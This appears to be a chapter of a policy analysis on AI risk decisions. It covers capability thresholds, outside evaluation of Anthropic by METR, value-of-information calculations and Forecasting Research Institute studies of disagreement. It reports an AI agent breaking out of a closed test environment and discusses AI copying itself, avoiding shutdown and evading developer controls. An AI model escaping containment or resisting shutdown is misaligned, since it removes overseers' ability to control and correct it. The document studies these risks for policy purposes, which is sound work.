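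A threshold is useful only if it leaves time to act. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If developers had set a limit 0.05 below the current loss, they would have had more than two years to prepare for it at the old rate, but less than four months at the new one.

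Measuring also takes time. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and Anthropic, working at twice its old pace, made as much progress in that time as it once would have made in 22 weeks. The result was therefore somewhat out of date when METR published it. This delay is the best argument for letting expectations trigger a rule, despite the disputes they cause.

Tests can also fail without giving any sign of it. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR had to rely partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant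 to AI research were getting harder to measure. A developer in this position should treat the lack of an upper limit as a reason for concern, because a rule that requires proof of danger will miss whatever the tests can't detect.

### Who checks, and what happens next

A company that measures its own progress has a stake in the result, and so far it has also set the terms for outside reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed another part of the August risk report in October, working only from the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. In November, METR had far more access but could not publish most of its best evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is unpaid but gets free use of the models from the companies it evaluates.

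Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for a more permanent arrangement, in which evaluators from several outside organizations would work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. They would follow how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. To check compliance with a limit on perplexity, inspectors would also need a common test, because each company currently measures loss on its own code. Outsiders can therefore compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create a shared dataset fairly easily.

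It is difficult to tell what the threshold led Anthropic to do differently after November 10. The company was already pursuing its Roadmap goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in early October the company completed one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic also writes the goals and can change them.

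Stopping development is expensive, and developers are reluctant to do it alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. OpenAI also argues for shared rules, so that careful developers don't fall behind. Yet OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment. This shows that a company may stop work despite the expense after an alarming incident, which is easier to act on than a small change in a measurement, such as from 1.9 to 2.1.

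Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The penalty needed to deter violations depends on how often inspectors catch them. Suppose a developer gains 20 units by secretly passing a limit, as much as a state gains by racing alone at a 10 percent risk in the game described earlier. The penalty has to be more than 40 units if inspectors catch half of all violations, and more than 200 if they catch only one in ten, which may be more than any government is willing to impose on one of its most valuable companies.

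## What it is worth to find out more before deciding

Inspections, audits and experiments take time and money. A government can work out in advance how much to pay for an answer, because the answer is worth only as much as it improves the government's decision.

### The value of an answer

The value of perfect information is the average gain from learning the truth before choosing. Suppose the probability p that alignment is hard is 0.375, the switching point in the payoff table. Proceed and Delay are then both worth 62.5. A government that knew the truth would choose Proceed if alignment is easy, for a payoff of 100, and Delay if it is hard, for a payoff of 50. Before hearing the answer, it can expect

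0.625 × 100 + 0.375 × 50 = 81.25.

Perfect information is therefore worth 81.25 − 62.5 = 18.75 units.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. The next table shows what happens if a test is right 80 percent of the time and the government acts on the result.

| Truth | Test result | Probability | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | "Easy" | 0.50 | Proceed | 100 |
| Easy | "Hard" | 0.125 | Delay | 70 |
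| Hard | "Hard" | 0.30 | Delay | 50 |
| Hard | "Easy" | 0.075 | Proceed | 0 |

The average payoff is 73.75, so the test is worth 11.25 units.

Information is worth most to someone at the switching point. When p is 5 percent, even perfect information is worth only 2.5, because Proceed is probably the right choice anyway. The 80 percent test is worth nothing at that p, because a "hard" result would raise p only to 17 percent, and Proceed would still be better. The test can change the choice only if p starts between 13 and 71 percent.

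A good compromise also makes information less valuable. Proceeding in stages, with payoffs of 90 and 40, is worth 71.25 at the same p without any test, so perfect information adds only 10. The value of the 80 percent test drops from 11.25 to 2.5. The value of a 70 percent test drops from 7.5 to zero, because neither result would make the government abandon Stages. Outside information is worth less partly because Stages already includes safety checks, which provide information along the way. If those checks were useless, the 80 percent test would be worth 11.25 again.

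Any loss from waiting for the result must be subtracted from these figures. If waiting reduces every payoff by 5 percent, a government that can choose only between Proceed and Delay should still wait, because its expected payoff is 70.1 if it waits and 62.5 if it doesn't, but a government that can proceed in stages should start at once. Waiting for the 80 percent test is worthwhile if it reduces payoffs by up to 15 percent in the first case and up to 3.4 percent in the second.

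### Looking for evidence that would settle a dispute

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies on what evidence would change people's minds about AI risk. In spring 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI will by 2100 cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

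Half of the participants were "concerned" experts, mostly AI safety researchers, and half were "skeptics", including nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). For eight weeks they debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

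The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which here meant questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change the participants' estimates of the risk. About 250 ideas led to 37 forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and what their risk estimate would be if the answer were "yes".

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer would change a person's estimate on average. If U is the catastrophe and C is a "yes", the score is

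P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U)),

where D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

D measures how far a new estimate q is from the old estimate p. A question scores well only if an answer that would change the estimate a lot is reasonably likely. To make the scores easier to interpret, the researchers divided them by the score of an ideal question, one whose answer reveals whether the catastrophe will happen.

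For example, suppose Alice puts the risk at 20 percent. She thinks the answer to a particular question has a 35 percent chance of being "yes", which would raise her estimate to 28 percent, while a "no" would lower it to 15.7 percent. That question scores 2.1 percent of the maximum.

Among the questions due to be resolved by 2030, the best for the concerned group, at 2.4 percent, was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates. The best for the skeptics, at 1.2 percent, was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent or more. Each group would thus learn most from seeing people it already trusted change their minds. When the researchers picked each person's own best question, the median score was 5.3 percent for the concerned group and 9.5 percent for the skeptics. Questions about faster American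 economic growth and mandatory testing of AI systems scored zero for the median member of both groups.

The most promising question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one member from each group, learning the answer would reduce the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. A "no" would narrow the gap to 19 points, but a "yes" would widen it to 30 because the concerned participant would become much more worried.

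### Why the two groups barely converged

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent during the project, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The debate contributed little even to this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Both sides could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main source of their disagreement. They differed more about timing. Both expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The groups' estimates of the probability of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years were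 much closer, at 40 and 30 percent.

The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Evidence about AI in 2030 can do little to settle how much to trust arguments with many steps.

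A skeptic's current estimate also limits how much they can expect it to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently see more than a 10 percent chance that new evidence will raise it above 1 percent, because the average of the possible future estimates has to equal the present one. During the project, one skeptic told the group that events of the next seven years had about a 50 percent chance of changing the skeptic's forecast, almost certainly upward, then noticed the inconsistency and raised the forecast tenfold.

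People are also unsure how they would react to evidence. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. With ten minutes to answer, the concerned group's median risk estimate given a "yes" was 37 percent. With an hour, it was 17 percent, lower than given a "no". Disasters would show that AI is dangerous, but they might also persuade governments to act. A score based on such answers is clearly unreliable, though with only 11 people in each group, some of the difference may be chance.

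### Better questions from interviews

In the second study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee sketched a path to extinction from AI and named events along it that would raise or lower the risk. The team turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much each answer would change their estimates.

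The team compared 13 of its questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the team's were nine times as informative on average. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every popular question.

The best new question due by 2030 was whether AI systems would take important rights or freedoms from large numbers of people, for example by keeping at least 5 percent of a country's adults from voting. It scored 3.6 percent of the maximum, compared with 0.28 percent for the best popular question. Interviews therefore seem to be a good way to find questions, but even the best questions leave nearly all the uncertainty unresolved. The sample of eight forecasters was also very small, and they made some of their judgments in a minute or less.

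In this study too, the same evidence could raise or lower the estimated risk. Experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI took away people's rights on this scale. A reader asked why such a warning would not lead to stronger safety measures. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts may have expected the warning to provoke little response.

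### What has happened to the cruxes

At least one of the 2023 cruxes now has an answer. It was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining Hilbert problems or one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Under the rules, researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, decide how the question resolves, but by the question's wording the answer is yes.

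Few participants had expected this. The median estimate was 10 percent in the concerned group and 20 percent among the skeptics. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the least optimistic quarter of a later expert panel gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Yet the answer should hardly affect anyone's view of the risk of an AI catastrophe. The question scored 0.3 percent of the maximum for the concerned group and zero for the skeptics.

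Two other cruxes are close to resolving "yes". One is whether a developer would try to disable an expensive AI system after it sought power, for example by evading its developer's controls. OpenAI's temporary halt in September, after an agent broke out of a test environment, may or may not count. The other is whether AI will forecast better than a team of superforecasters in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute has announced that several models already match them, but Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human results in the comparison date from 2024. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters.

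The institute doesn't seem to have surveyed the 22 participants again, so it isn't known whether these events changed their minds. Its newer surveys of a larger panel show modest changes in opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, nine months after their first ratings. They were rating how important AI will be, not how dangerous. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. About three-quarters stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

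The same panel suggests a better crux than most of those from 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. For someone who gives rapid progress a 25 percent chance and slow progress 75 percent, learning which one occurs would score about 8 percent of the maximum under the 2023 formula. However, this study defines the catastrophe more broadly than the earlier one did. Also, "rapid" means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, and many decisions would already have been made by the time anyone could confirm that.

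Forecasters' past accuracy has not shown whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 predictions made in 2022 whose outcomes were known by mid-2025, and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found similar accuracy among people who expect human-level AI by 2030 and people who expect it later.

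### Changing a belief and changing a decision

The institute's scores measure how much an answer would change someone's beliefs. A government needs to know whether the answer would change its choice.

Suppose an adviser shares the concerned group's median answers and uses the estimated risk of catastrophe as p in the payoff table. Answering the group's highest-scoring question, about alignment researchers changing their minds, would move the estimate to either 6 or 32 percent. Both are below the switching point of 37.5 percent, so the adviser would recommend Proceed either way, and the answer would be worth nothing for this decision.

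The question of whether there will be a war between major powers scored slightly lower, but a war would raise the estimate to 40 percent and change the advice to Delay. Learning the answer is still worth only about a quarter of a unit, because the adviser puts the chance of war at 11.5 percent and Delay would then be only two units better than Proceed.

An adviser who values a catastrophe at −1,000 instead of 0 has a switching point of 2.8 percent and would need different evidence. The only answer that could persuade this adviser to proceed is that researchers will find a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who have studied the problem accept. That answer would lower the adviser's estimate to 2 percent. No answer would change the median skeptic's advice at either switching point, because even the most alarming one would raise the skeptic's estimate only to 1.3 percent.

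One participant saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity. On that view, the exact probability is hardly worth researching.

### Measuring whether computing power limits AI research

The dispute over a software intelligence explosion is a better candidate for research, because the answer affects several decisions and experiments could provide part of it. Neither data on companies' spending nor counts of published papers have settled the dispute. Estimates based on papers put r, which determines whether software progress keeps accelerating, somewhat above 1. But if computing power accounts for two-thirds of the contribution to research, and σ (the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor) equals 1, extra labor alone has a third of the effect and the estimates all fall below 1.

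One proposed experiment would randomly assign researchers computing budgets of different sizes and compare how much the researchers improve an algorithm. The table shows how much research a team would get done with less computing power. It uses the earlier production function, with equal weights for labor and computing power.

| Computing power left | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
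| One-half | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| One-tenth | 24% | 32% | 46% |
| One-hundredth | 4% | 10% | 35% |

Halving the computing budgets would reveal almost nothing, because the three values of σ predict nearly the same result. Cutting the budgets to a hundredth would clearly distinguish the values. This changes the ratio of labor to computing power by the same factor as hiring a hundred times as many researchers, and it is much easier for a company to do.

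Another proposal is to test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of computing power matters less, because researchers can make progress with small experiments. A third is to measure how much recent progress came from better training data instead of better algorithms. If most of it came from data, a software intelligence explosion would be less likely.

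Only a few companies can afford to run these experiments at the scale of the largest training runs. Results from human researchers may also apply poorly to AI researchers that are smarter or much faster. Someone also has to decide how to measure a useful discovery. One critic would rather study the obstacles to automating AI research, such as AI's need for large amounts of data and its difficulty in learning on the job. Studying those obstacles might show sooner whether full automation is close, but it wouldn't show what would happen afterward.

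### Which parameters to measure first

The next table ranks parameters from the earlier cases by how much a modest research effort could improve a decision. The ranking is a judgment based on how much depends on each parameter's value and how easily someone could find it out.

| Parameter | What depends on it | How measurable it is |
|---|---|---|
| How fast security fixes reach users | How long defenders need a new model before everyone else | Easily, by counting updates |
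| How often safety checks catch a misaligned AI | Whether Stages is better than Proceed or Delay | Partly, by planting known faults |
| How well labor replaces computing power (σ) | Whether a small lead becomes decisive and how long a hardware cap works | Partly, by experiments inside AI companies |
| How often inspectors find a secret project | Whether a treaty is stable | Partly, by trial inspections |
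| How fast safety work lowers the risk | Whether to wait no time at all or more than ten years | Poorly, because nobody can observe the risk |
| How hard it is to align superintelligence | Almost every strategy | Very poorly before it exists |
| The minimum energy needed to erase a bit | Nothing in the next few years | Very well |

If importance were all that mattered, the first question to investigate would be how hard it is to align superintelligence. Even weak evidence about this can be valuable. When the only options are Proceed and Delay, a test that is right 60 percent of the time is worth 3.75 units at the switching point. But the same test is worth nothing once Stages is also an option, which is a reason to find out first whether the safety checks work.

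### When research is dangerous

Some questions about advanced AI may be answerable only by building it. Suppose the 80 percent test requires building a system that might escape and cause a catastrophe, which has a payoff of 0. At the payoff table's switching point, the test is worth running only if the chance of such a catastrophe is below 15 percent, or 3.4 percent if Stages is available. For someone who assigns catastrophe a payoff of −1,000 and is undecided between Proceed and Delay, the limit is 1.6 percent. The people running the experiment may accept more risk than that, because they get the scientific credit while everyone shares the danger.

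Results can be dangerous even if the experiment is safe. A team that learns to do good research with a hundredth of the usual computing power has measured something important about σ, but it may also have found a way around a cap on hardware. The team could show its methods to inspectors and publish only the estimate, but outsiders would then have to take much of the result on trust, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic. Learning how close a rival is can also make competitors more reckless.

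### When the answer comes too late

A test result has no value for a decision that has already been made. If there is a 50 percent chance that competitors will force the decision before the 80 percent test is finished, the test's value drops from 11.25 to about 5.6, before subtracting any losses from waiting.

The question about METR could be answered "yes" at any time, but it can't be answered "no" until the end of 2030. Most of the expected agreement between the two groups depends on a "no". The AI Futures Project expects AI to make human researchers unnecessary in 2027. If that is right, a "no", the most reassuring evidence on the list, would arrive about three years after governments need it.

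Planners could set earlier deadlines, for example by asking whether a model will pass a particular test of self-copying by next June, though a "no" would then be less reassuring. The questions would also need more precise wording. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that "avoiding being shut down" could mean renting servers from several companies or, much harder, breaking into secure computing centers. Evaluators who disagreed about the meaning could spend months arguing over the result.
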